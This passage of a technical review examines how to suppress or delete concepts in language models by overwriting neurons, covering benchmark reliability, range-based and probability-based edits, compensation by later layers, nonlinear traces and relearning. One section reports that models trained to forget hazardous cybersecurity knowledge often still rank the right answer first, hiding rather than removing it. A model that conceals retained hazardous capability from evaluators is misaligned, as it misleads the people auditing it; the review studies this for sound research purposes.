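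score = (A_after − A_before)/(A_best − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the biased probe's accuracies before and after the edit, and A_best is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If these are 0.65, 0.77 and 0.95, the score is (0.77 − 0.65)/(0.95 − 0.65) = 0.4, so the edit achieved 40 per cent of the possible improvement.

Targeted Probe Perturbation uses a set of classes, such as five professions, and trains a probe for each. The test removes the features for one class at a time and records how much every probe's accuracy falls:

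score = average fall for the targeted class − average fall for the other classes

If removing the features for "dentist" lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 0.05, the contribution from "dentist" is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on more than 200 autoencoders. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, separated concepts best on both tests but reconstructed activations less accurately than some others. With most other designs, larger autoencoders separated concepts less well, possibly because they split each concept over more features.

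These results now look less secure, because Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, advises against using either test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that repeating Targeted Probe Perturbation on the same autoencoder with different random seeds gave an average score of 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021 when the test removed 50 features. When the tests removed 500 features, scores on both fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin also tried both tests on artificial activations with known features. At its usual setting of 10 features, Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders, and scores from Targeted Probe Perturbation were unrelated to how closely the autoencoders' features matched the true ones.

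RAVEL's combined score was much more stable, varying by about 0.2 per cent between seeds. Chanin could not check this score against known features, because it requires a real language model. The audit is about ranking autoencoders, so it doesn't rule out using the individual accuracy figures to examine a single edit. A table of how much worse each concept's probe performs when the analyst overwrites each set of neurons can still show which concepts share neurons. But both probe-based tests use only the stored activations, without running the rest of the model, so an edit could do well on them without changing what the model writes.

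## Neurons that respond to several concepts

Overwriting a neuron deletes all the information that later layers could get from its activation. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 2 when a photograph contains stripes and by 3 when it contains spots, and is otherwise 0. Overwriting it with 0 removes its signal for stripes, but also its signal for spots, even in photographs without stripes. This sharing is the main cause of spillover, and a better ranking of neurons cannot prevent it if the neurons that carry the target concept also carry others.

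One way to limit the damage is to overwrite a neuron only when its activation suggests that the target concept is present. In the example, an edit that acts only on activations between 1 and 2.5 would remove stripes and leave spots alone. It would fail on a photograph that has both, because the activation would be 5, which is outside the range. Replacing the 5 with 3 would remove only the stripes, but the analyst would have to know how much of the 5 came from spots.

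### Do different concepts occupy different ranges?

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on text classification. They used BERT and GPT-2 models fine-tuned for the task, and prompted Llama 3.2 3B with a few examples. Their concepts were the classes in each dataset. AG-News, for instance, divides news articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output vector.

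Researchers ranked neurons for each class by their average absolute activation on texts of that class. In GPT-2, the top 30 per cent of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30 per cent for negative ones overlapped by more than 60 per cent, while two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30 per cent. But this overlap probably overstates how many neurons respond to several concepts. A neuron whose activation is always near 50 will rank high for every class and count as shared, even if its activation carries no information about any of them.

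They then examined how each neuron's activations were distributed within a class and found the distribution close to normal. In Llama, between 91 and 100 per cent of neurons, depending on the dataset, never differed from the normal curve by more than 10 percentage points in cumulative probability. This isn't surprising, because each coordinate of a layer's output adds up contributions from many hidden units, and sums of many separate amounts tend towards a normal curve whatever the amounts represent.

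Suppression depends on whether the curves for different classes are far enough apart. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as limited, but their measurements vary a lot. The overlap between pairs of AG-News classes was below 25 per cent in 52 per cent of cases in BERT, 23 per cent in GPT-2 and 18 per cent in Llama. In another 28 per cent of cases in Llama, it was above 75 per cent.

One neuron in Llama had activations on science and technology articles that were near their average when the articles were about computer chips. Articles towards the top of the activation range were partly about business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. Those towards the bottom touched on world news or sport, including one about gene-altered "marathon" runners. A language model identified these themes after the researchers told it which part of the range each group of texts came from, so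 the example is more of an illustration than a test.

### Overwriting only within a range

The method that Haider and colleagues built on this, NeuronLens, takes each selected neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on examples of the target concept and applies the rule

a′ = 0 if μ − 2.5σ ≤ a ≤ μ + 2.5σ, and a′ = a otherwise

If the activations on inputs with the concept are normally distributed, the range contains about 98.8 per cent of them. The better the neuron separates these inputs from other inputs, the fewer activations on other inputs are overwritten, as the four-neuron example shows.

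| Neuron | Distance between means, in standard deviations | Range overwritten | Inputs without the concept that fall in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.75 to 3.25 | 7% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 0 | −2 to 3 | 99% |
| 4 | 1 | −2 to 8 | 93% |

The rule nearly always acts only when it should for neuron 1, but for neuron 4 it is hardly different from overwriting the neuron on every input. Narrowing the range would affect fewer inputs but suppress the target concept less. When Haider and colleagues widened the range, suppression of the target stopped improving at around 2.4 to 2.7 standard deviations, while damage to other classes kept growing.

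The table gives the drops in accuracy they measured on AG-News, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. "Whole" means setting the selected neurons to zero on every input, and "range" means applying the rule.

| Model | Neurons selected | Target class: whole | Target class: range | Other classes: whole | Other classes: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50% | 0.271 | 0.261 | −0.012 | −0.013 |
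| GPT-2 | 50% | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.155 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.660 | 0.484 |

In GPT-2, the range rule suppressed the target almost as thoroughly and reduced the damage to other classes by more than half. In Llama, it also did less damage, but the edited model still misclassified about half of the other articles, all of which it had classified correctly before the edit. In BERT, neither version suppressed the target very thoroughly, and accuracy on the other classes rose slightly.

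Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage. In GPT-2, the average probability of the correct answer for other classes fell by 0.223 with the range rule and by 0.163 with whole-neuron zeroing. But on the two other datasets with more than two classes, the range rule did better on this measure too.

The range rule's clearest advantage was on general text. Zeroing the neurons selected for AG-News classes raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia from 7.0 to 12.8, while the range rule raised it only to 8.0. The average score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 0.53 to 0.51 with whole-neuron zeroing but did not fall with the range rule. Overwriting whole neurons with a mean raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8 points across the three datasets, compared with 4.6 to 5.8 for zeroing. Writing in a mean only within the range raised perplexity by less than 0.7.

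### How many neurons, and which ones

These edits cover 384 neurons in a GPT-2 layer (half of them) and more than 900 in a Llama layer (30 per cent), whereas de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite overwrote a few dozen at most in the train experiments. Such large sets are likely to include neurons important to other classes, so the range rule's advantage over whole-neuron overwriting may be smaller when fewer neurons are selected. When Haider and colleagues varied the number in GPT-2, accuracy dropped steeply beyond 50 per cent under whole-neuron zeroing but declined gradually up to 100 per cent under the range rule. Choosing the right number therefore matters less with the range rule.

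Haider and colleagues did not use a probe to select neurons either. In an appendix, they compare their ranking by average absolute activation with two other rankings. For this comparison, they use texts that express six emotions and zero the top 30 per cent of neurons on every input. The table again shows drops in accuracy.

| Ranking | GPT-2: target | GPT-2: others | Llama: target | Llama: others |
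|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | 0.735 | 0.103 | 0.805 | 0.511 |
| Difference of means | 0.524 | 0.086 | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| Probe weights | 0.052 | 0.018 | 0.177 | 0.169 |

Zeroing the neurons with the largest probe weights hardly suppressed the target in GPT-2, and in Llama it reduced accuracy on the target and on other emotions almost equally. This is not strong evidence against selecting neurons with a probe, because the comparison favours ranking by activation. Zeroing changes each neuron by the size of its activation, so ranking by activation picks the neurons that the edit will change most. Absolute probe weights tend to favour neurons with small activations unless the analyst rescales the weights first, and zeroing a small activation changes little. Writing concept-absent values into neurons chosen by rescaled weights might have given a different result. The experiment does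 show that analysts should avoid combining a ranking by absolute probe weight with zeroing. The exact figures for Llama are also uncertain, since accuracy on the other emotions falls by 0.511 in this comparison but by 0.696 in the main results, for what appears to be the same test.

All the main results come from edits near the end of the network, and each concept was also one of the answers the model could give. Stopping a classifier from answering "sport" that late in the network is easier than removing sport as a topic that earlier layers use for other purposes. Editing GPT-2's second or third layer reduced accuracy by about 0.7 on the target emotion, but also by more than 0.5 on the others. The curves for different classes began to separate only around the fifth or sixth layer.

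### Suppressing in proportion to the probability

The range rule treats every activation inside the range alike, even if it is more typical of another concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, by some of the same researchers, replaces this with a gradual rule called attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP). If the k concepts in a dataset are equally common, the probability that an activation a came from an input with concept c is

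π_c(a) = f_c(a) / [f₁(a) + f₂(a) + … + f_k(a)]

Each f is the estimated density of the neuron's activation on inputs with one of the concepts. The method then multiplies the activation by the probability that it did not come from the target:

a′ = [1 − π_c(a)] × a

It applies this only within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean, because the density estimates are unreliable further out. The two rules compare as follows for neuron 1 in the four-neuron example, with "present" and "absent" as the two concepts.

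| Activation | Probability of the concept | After APP | After the range rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | outside the range | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2.0 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 0 |

Suppose again that the network's output is y = a₁ + 0.5a₄. On a typical input with the concept, APP lowers y from 3.5 to 0.57, close to the ideal 0.5. On a typical input without it, APP lowers y from 0.5 to 0.31. AurA, which scales each neuron by a fixed factor, gives 0.73 and 0.24 for the same two inputs. The range rule gives 0 in both cases, because neuron 4's typical activation without the concept lies well inside its range.

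APP acts on every neuron in the layer, including those unrelated to the concept. If a neuron has the same distribution for all k concepts, the probability is 1/k, so APP reduces its activation by half with two concepts and by a quarter with four. Shrinking all the activations equally just before the model computes the final word scores would not change the words' ranking, which may be one reason the side effects were small. APP also needs examples of the other concepts and can account only for those the analyst supplies.

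### Ordinary neurons and sparse autoencoder features

The researchers applied both rules, along with AurA and whole-neuron zeroing, to Gemma 2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They edited either ordinary neurons (coordinates of the residual stream just before the model computes its final word scores) or the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations. They made these edits only at the position where the model gives its answer.

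The next table shows results for AG-News in Gemma. The autoencoder had about 65,000 features, of which 93 were active on average. In each cell, the first two figures are the drops in accuracy for the target class and for other classes, and the third is the rise in perplexity.

| Method | Ordinary neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| APP | 0.356 / 0.008 / 0.39 | 0.624 / 0.022 / 0.23 |
| AurA | 0.151 / 0.039 / 2.13 | 0.593 / 0.015 / 0.59 |
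| Range rule | 0.276 / 0.194 / 1.03 | 0.672 / 0.085 / 0.54 |
| Whole units set to zero | 0.284 / 0.187 / 16.91 | 0.674 / 0.071 / 4.76 |

With ordinary neurons, APP was by far the most precise method in this test and disrupted general text the least. It was less successful on some other datasets, where accuracy on the target fell by only 0.066 for emotions and 0.092 for types of named entity, such as people and places. In those cases, the model kept most of its ability to give the target answer.

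The range rule and whole-neuron zeroing had precision scores within 0.02 of each other on four of the five datasets, where precision is the fall for the target minus the fall for the others. The range rule's large gain in GPT-2 therefore did not carry over to ordinary neurons in Gemma, although it still raised perplexity much less than zeroing did.

Autoencoder features allowed more precise suppression than ordinary neurons with nearly every gradual method. Across the Gemma tests, APP was more precise with features in 38 of 40 comparisons, and AurA in all 40. Setting whole features to zero was more precise than setting whole neurons to zero in only 19 of 40. For parts of speech, zeroing the top 30 per cent of features reduced accuracy by 0.676 for both the target and the others. Features are often shared between concepts too. All four parts of speech shared about 38 per cent of their 80 most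 active ordinary neurons, and about 18 per cent of their 80 most active features in a smaller autoencoder.

To explain the difference, the researchers measured how far apart each unit's activation distributions were for the various concepts. With M as the average of the k densities and H as entropy, a measure of spread, the score is

separability = √{[H(M) − average of H(f₁), …, H(f_k)] / log₂ k}

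The score is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. In Gemma, ordinary neurons averaged between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on the dataset, and the features of the autoencoder in the table averaged between 0.45 and 0.71. Higher scores correlated with more precise suppression, at 0.77 for the gradual methods. Part of that correlation arises because features had both higher scores and better results than neurons. The scoring also favours autoencoders because it automatically gives 1 to any unit that is active for only one concept.

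In the DeepSeek model, applying APP to autoencoder features was more precise than applying it to ordinary neurons, but it raised perplexity more, by 1.3 to 7.1 compared with 0.03 to 0.27. Ordinary neurons may therefore be the better choice for an analyst who mainly wants to avoid side effects on general text, although they suppress the concept less thoroughly. The tables show results from a single run, but repeated runs on selected datasets gave the same ranking of methods.

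### The 2026 dispute over neurons

These experiments define neurons as coordinates of a layer's output. Hidden units may each respond to fewer concepts. In October and November 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire argued that hidden units are much easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. If they are right, overwriting hidden units should affect other concepts less, though neither they nor their critics tested selecting units with a probe and overwriting them.

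Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. Weak activations tend to come from related ideas. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

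This suggests that the side effects of overwriting hidden units would mostly be on neighbouring concepts. Overwriting the *Titanic* neuron might slightly weaken the model's handling of steamships, but probably not of grammar or chemistry. It also suggests treating the two poles separately. If the positive pole represents the target concept and the negative pole represents something else, writing a constant into the neuron removes both, whereas replacing only positive activations would leave the negative pole unchanged.

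Tigges and colleagues tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each word fragment to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. For strong activations, simulating a neuron's behaviour from its description reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

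The ablation result is promising for suppression, because if a concept neuron activates only weakly in its other uses, losing those uses should do little harm. But the experiment chose the weakest activations separately for each word fragment, so it could zero a neuron at one fragment and leave it alone at the next. Suppression normally overwrites the same neurons everywhere, including where they are strongly active for another reason. The 95 per cent accuracy is also for distinguishing the target concept from random text, whereas an analyst needs to distinguish it from related concepts.

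If strong activations matter most, the range rule could be a poor choice for hidden units. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on a tenth of the inputs with the target concept and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so the rule overwrites activations between −6.5 and 8.5. It would replace the zeros with zeros and leave every 10 unchanged. APP uses the same limits and would fail too. A cap that lowers only activations above some level seen when the concept is absent would avoid this problem.

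### Replies to the Goodfire results

Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the ablation test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number needed for each word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose much less in some other families, and only 1.4-fold in Granite.

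According to the reply, the original figure of 7.8 per cent is also too low, because Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that processes every word fragment. If its neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. When all the neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12 per cent to stay within the same limit. That is still a small minority, so the correction weakens the finding without overturning it. The growing numbers are a reason to expect that suppressing a concept will require larger sets of neurons in larger models, but the test counts the neurons needed for everything the model does at a given word, so it provides little direct evidence about any one concept.

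inneratom-ai also found that neurons in experts can look selective because the router has already sorted the inputs. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same word fragments with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. The check did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the word itself.

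In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) focuses on the inputs researchers use to study neurons. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations nobody has yet observed, and a neuron that looks simple on common text may behave differently in those situations. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. An analyst who checked an edit only on typical text could easily miss its effect on text about tornadoes.

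*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on principal components accounted for more of the network's function and were easier to interpret. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another early image classifier, but reports that 99 to 100 per cent became easy to interpret after changes to the architecture. These findings need not conflict, since how much concepts share neurons may depend on the network. Results from one architecture are therefore a poor guide to spillover in another.

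### What a neuron contributes

A neuron may respond to several kinds of input and still have the same effect on the output each time, so Shone and Dunlap, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, looked at the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. They translated these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change at an intermediate layer affects the model's later output, averaged over many positions in text. From these readings, they estimated that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

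If this holds generally, the problem of stripes and spots in one photograph, where no simple range rule works, should be rare. However, the figure depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and that an improved version of the lens more reliably reveals the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. The figure also doesn't rule out neurons that contribute different concepts at different times. For such a neuron, a range rule would prevent spillover only if its activations for those concepts differed in strength or sign.

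For the neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, an automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention John. A linear probe also relies on when neurons are active, so it could rank this neuron highly for a concept that has little to do with what the neuron adds to the output. Inspecting the selected neurons' added vectors before overwriting the neurons would be an easy way to catch such cases.

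In their second article, Shone and Dunlap compare neurons with trained tools. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, using passages that activated them, descriptions and J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This favours keeping a trained probe for detecting a concept. The neurons' vectors also steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Steering works by adding a vector, though, and a single neuron's vector may be enough to add a concept that many other neurons also supply.

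Facts appear to be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. Suppressing one fact could therefore mean overwriting many neurons that are individually easy to understand, and weakening the related concepts too.

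## Concepts that survive or return after suppression

A concept can still influence the output even when a probe no longer detects it. Unselected neurons may carry copies of the concept, later layers may compensate for the edit, or the remaining information may be in a form that no linear probe can detect. Retraining can also restore a concept that an edit had removed.

### Copies in unselected neurons

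Suppose ten neurons all carry the target concept. Each has a mean activation one standard deviation higher when the concept is present, and their noise is independent. The best possible probe on n of these neurons has

accuracy = Φ(√n / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With all ten neurons, the probe is right about 94 per cent of the time. Now suppose the analyst trains a probe that may use only five neurons, then overwrites those five with constants. The probe gives the same answer for every input, which looks like complete suppression. But a new probe on the other five is still right 87 per cent of the time, and the network's later layers can read those neurons too. Overwriting nine of the ten leaves an accuracy of 69 per cent. The last neuron therefore accounts for 19 points, more than the first five together, and an edit that misses only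 a few copies may achieve little.

One remedy is to train a new probe on the edited activations, overwrite the neurons it relies on, and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing. INLP does the same with directions instead of neurons. With either method, each round is likely to remove other concepts as well.

Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts in language models, and for 15 of them, they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to erase each fact, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The probability of the right answer fell gradually as they removed more neurons. Most of these neurons represented different concepts related to the fact, so they were not exact copies of one another.

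When the researchers changed the neurons involved in recalling that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered with Borges, another famous Latin American writer. Some information about the kind of author had presumably survived. This might be a good result if the goal was to remove only that fact, but it would be a failure if the goal was to suppress Latin American literature as a concept. A test that looked only for "García Márquez" would count it as a success in either case.

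### Later layers that compensate

Even if no copies remain in the edited layer, a later layer may obtain the concept from somewhere else. Suppose a neuron's activation a is 3 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. An attention block also fetches a second signal c from earlier words, which is 2 with the concept and 0 without it. A later neuron computes

b = max(0, c − a)

and the output is y = a + b. With the concept present, b is 0 and y is 3. Overwriting a with 0 raises b to 2, so y falls only to 2, when the correct value without the concept is 0. A probe at the edited layer would detect nothing. The analyst would also have had no reason to select b, because it is inactive in ordinary runs.

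Wang and colleagues found backups of this kind in GPT-2 small in 2022, using sentences in which the model must complete "Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They switched off the attention heads that copied the name to the output. Other heads took over, and the model's preference for the right name dropped by only about 5 per cent. *The Hydra Effect* reported a similar effect in a seven-billion-parameter model in 2023. When the researchers removed one attention layer's output during factual recall, a later attention layer often contributed more. They had trained the model without dropout, so dropout can't explain the backups.

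Other kinds of compensation make an edit look weaker without restoring the concept. *The Hydra Effect* also describes late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the most likely word. Suppose a neuron adds a = 3 to the output and such a block subtracts half of a, leaving 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Overwriting a with 0 then lowers the output by 1.5 instead of 3. The concept no longer affects the output, but the neuron seems only half as important as it would if judged by its own contribution. McDougall and colleagues traced part of this behaviour to heads that lower the score of a word the model is about to copy. In one narrow task, these heads explained 39 per cent of the compensation.

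Normalisation has a similar effect. Most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before computing word scores. Suppose two perpendicular contributions, of lengths 3 and 4, both support the right word. Their combined vector has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 they add 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 to the word's score. If an edit removes the shorter one, the remaining vector has length 4, and rescaling it to length 1 raises the other contribution from 0.8 to 1. The score falls by 29 per cent, whereas without rescaling it would fall by 43 per cent.

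Rushing and Nanda followed up this work in 2024 by switching off single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of chosen tasks. The models often compensated for the missing head, but usually only in part, and the amount varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes the right word ended up with a higher score than before. Normalisation made up for as much as 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, and small sets of neurons accounted for some of the rest.

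All these experiments switched off heads or whole layers and measured word scores. They are good evidence that later layers respond to an edit, but they don't show how much of a concept returns after an analyst overwrites a few dozen neurons. An analyst could test this by placing a validation probe at every later layer and checking whether its accuracy recovers. Overwriting neurons in several layers makes recovery harder but causes more side effects.

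### Traces that a linear probe cannot read

Consider two neurons whose activations are always −1 or +1. When the concept is present they have the same sign, and when it is absent they have opposite signs. Each neuron is positive half the time in both cases, so on its own it reveals nothing. Every method that scores neurons separately gives both a score no better than chance, and logistic regression gives both a weight of zero. Yet two ordinary neurons in the next layer are enough to read the concept:

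max(0, a₁ + a₂) + max(0, −a₁ − a₂)

This sum is 2 with the concept and 0 without it. Overwriting either a₁ or a₂ with 0 would make the sum 1 in both cases, but none of these rankings would lead an analyst to select either neuron.

A neuron that has the same value on every input carries no information, so with ordinary overwriting such traces can survive only in the unselected neurons. Edits that depend on the activation are less safe. In the earlier example, the range rule sets neuron 1 to exactly 0 on 98.8 per cent of the inputs with the concept and on about 7 per cent of the others. A classifier that checks whether the activation is exactly 0 would detect the concept with about 96 per cent accuracy. Later layers may not use such an odd signal, but a nonlinear probe could easily find it.

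Avitan and colleagues' experiments with MANCE suggest that nonlinear traces are common after linear erasure. After LEACE, a newly trained nonlinear probe beat the best constant guess in 34 of 39 combinations of language model and concept. They then added a step that removes the largest differences in how activations vary together, the kind of pattern in the two-neuron example. This cut the probe's average advantage over guessing from about 19 percentage points to about 9, so much of the remaining information was fairly simple in form, though not linear.

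The amount left also depended on the concept. Linear methods were already enough for sycophancy, while gender was the hardest to remove because it was strongly correlated with profession. The strongest version of MANCE reduced the gender probe to chance accuracy in 3 of 13 models when accuracy on profession could fall by at most one point, and in 12 when the limit was five points. These results depend on the probe, a small network with 128 hidden units, and Avitan and colleagues point out that another method might still recover the concept. They also edited whole activation vectors, so the figures do not carry over directly to overwriting neurons.

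### Relearning after pruning

Further training can undo an edit that passed every test. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied this in three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They trained each model to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked coordinates of the layers' output vectors by the difference of means to find the neurons for place names, and pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero. Finally, they retrained the models on the original task.

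Pruning almost destroyed DistilBERT's ability to recognise names, but two passes through the training data restored most of it. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, concept neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, concept neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
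| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After retraining, the concept reappeared in different layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer, layer 6, had the largest share of neurons strongly associated with place names, at 22 per cent. After retraining, its share was 9 per cent, and layer 4 had the largest, at 20 per cent. In DistilGPT2 the peak moved from layer 6 to layer 5, while in GPT-2 the concept ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers. Neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to something similar before. One in DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes it responded to "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and after eight passes "Bronze" was again among the words it responded to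 most strongly, alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

This is an early and much simplified experiment, and some of its results have less interesting explanations. Pruning removed mostly neurons from the later layers, so some shift towards earlier layers was almost inevitable. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did far more damage than pruning the supposed concept neurons, which casts doubt on whether the right neurons were selected in that model. DistilGPT2 also performed better after retraining than before pruning, so part of its recovery probably came from the extra training. Most importantly, the retraining data contained labelled place names, so the models were being taught the concept again, and their quick recovery doesn't show that a hidden copy had survived.

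More recent methods edit weights more selectively. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) presents PISCES, which breaks the vectors in MLP blocks into interpretable features and removes those tied to a concept. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it reduced accuracy on the target concept to as little as 7.7 per cent, and it improved on leading methods by up to 31 per cent in specificity and up to 38 per cent in robustness. Lasting removal remains difficult, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods, which train a finished model to lose particular knowledge, fail after a few steps of adversarial retraining.

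### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning is a different technique from overwriting neurons, but researchers have the same difficulty telling whether it has worked. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic's Fellows programme, examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The usual test is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and some of the models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

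Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some methods seem to disrupt the model's processing when a text concerns the forbidden subject. Others seem to let the model work out the answer and then suppress it shortly before the output. In both cases, a low exam score, like a probe's failure to detect a concept, shows only that one way of reading the knowledge has stopped working.

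The finding doesn't cover all unlearning. Nine of the 23 models did not meet this criterion, and picking the right answer from a short list requires less knowledge than producing it unaided. But the finding does show that a low score isn't sufficient evidence of removal. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft study that also found a gap between appearing to forget information and making it hard to recover.

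### Reserving a place for the concept

These problems arise partly because the analyst has to search a finished network for a concept that may be anywhere in it. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* proposes choosing the concept's location before training starts. The researchers tested this on small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Each input was a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. The networks compressed each colour into a vector z of four or five numbers and scaled it to length 1.

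The target concept was "red", with a reserved direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0). In simplified form, training minimises

reconstruction error + λ₁ × crowding + λ₂ × (1 − z·v)

The crowding term is large when different colours have nearly identical vectors. The last term applies only to examples labelled "red" and is zero when z points exactly along v. Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples, or 0.09 per cent, had this label. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* explains that the arrangement of everything without a label is left to training.

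To suppress red, the researchers subtracted the part of z that lies along v. For pure red this leaves nothing, so the second half of the network has to produce some fixed colour. If that colour is middle grey, the mean squared error is

[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 0.25

The measured error was 0.28, and the network turned red into a dark grey. The errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white stayed at zero to two decimal places.

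Permanent deletion was harder to limit to red. Zeroing the weights of the reserved dimension raised the error for red by 0.33, but it also raised the error for cyan by 0.34, because the network had placed cyan, the opposite of red, at the negative end of the same dimension. The researchers therefore trained a second set of networks with additional terms that pushed all colours away from the reserved dimension, so that only the labelled examples were drawn to it. Deletion then raised the error for red by 0.34, close to the 1/3 expected if the network replaced red with a random colour, and no longer affected cyan.

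These results come from one network of each kind. The researchers trained 60 of each and chose from the best, favouring the one in which damage depended most closely on similarity to red. Across all 60 runs, similarity to red explained an average of 95 per cent of the variation in damage from suppression, with little difference between runs. The average for deletion was 86 per cent, and it varied much more between runs.

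The main limitation is scale. The colour networks had one or two hidden layers of 10 or 16 units on each side of a compressed vector, and everything had to pass through that vector. In a transformer, the residual stream could carry the concept past the reserved dimension. Concepts in language are also harder to label than colours, and anchoring many at once could interfere with training. The researchers suggest testing a model the size of GPT-2 next. They also warn that deletion may leave structural traces, and that a tidy layout might make the traces easier to find.

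### What suppression and deletion can establish

Deleting a set of neurons' outgoing weights can have exactly the same effect on the output as overwriting their activations. Zeroing the weights that lead out of a hidden unit is equivalent to setting its activation to 0. To fix the activation permanently at another constant vⱼ, an analyst can zero the same weights and add vⱼdⱼ to the MLP block's constant term. Copies of the concept in other neurons survive either edit, and later layers can compensate for both.

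Suppression is reversible, so an analyst can run the same input with and without the edit and try several replacement values. This makes it useful for testing whether an output depends on the selected neurons. It does not show that the network has lost the concept, because the weights that compute it are still there and anyone who controls the code can turn the edit off.

Deletion persists when someone copies the weights, so it can support the claim that particular weights no longer contribute. Claiming that the concept itself is gone takes more evidence, including new probes, nonlinear probes and differently worded tests of the output. Retraining is a further test, but it needs a comparison network that never learned the concept, because any capable network can learn a concept such as place names from labelled examples. If the edited network learns much faster than the comparison network,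 some of the old knowledge probably survived.

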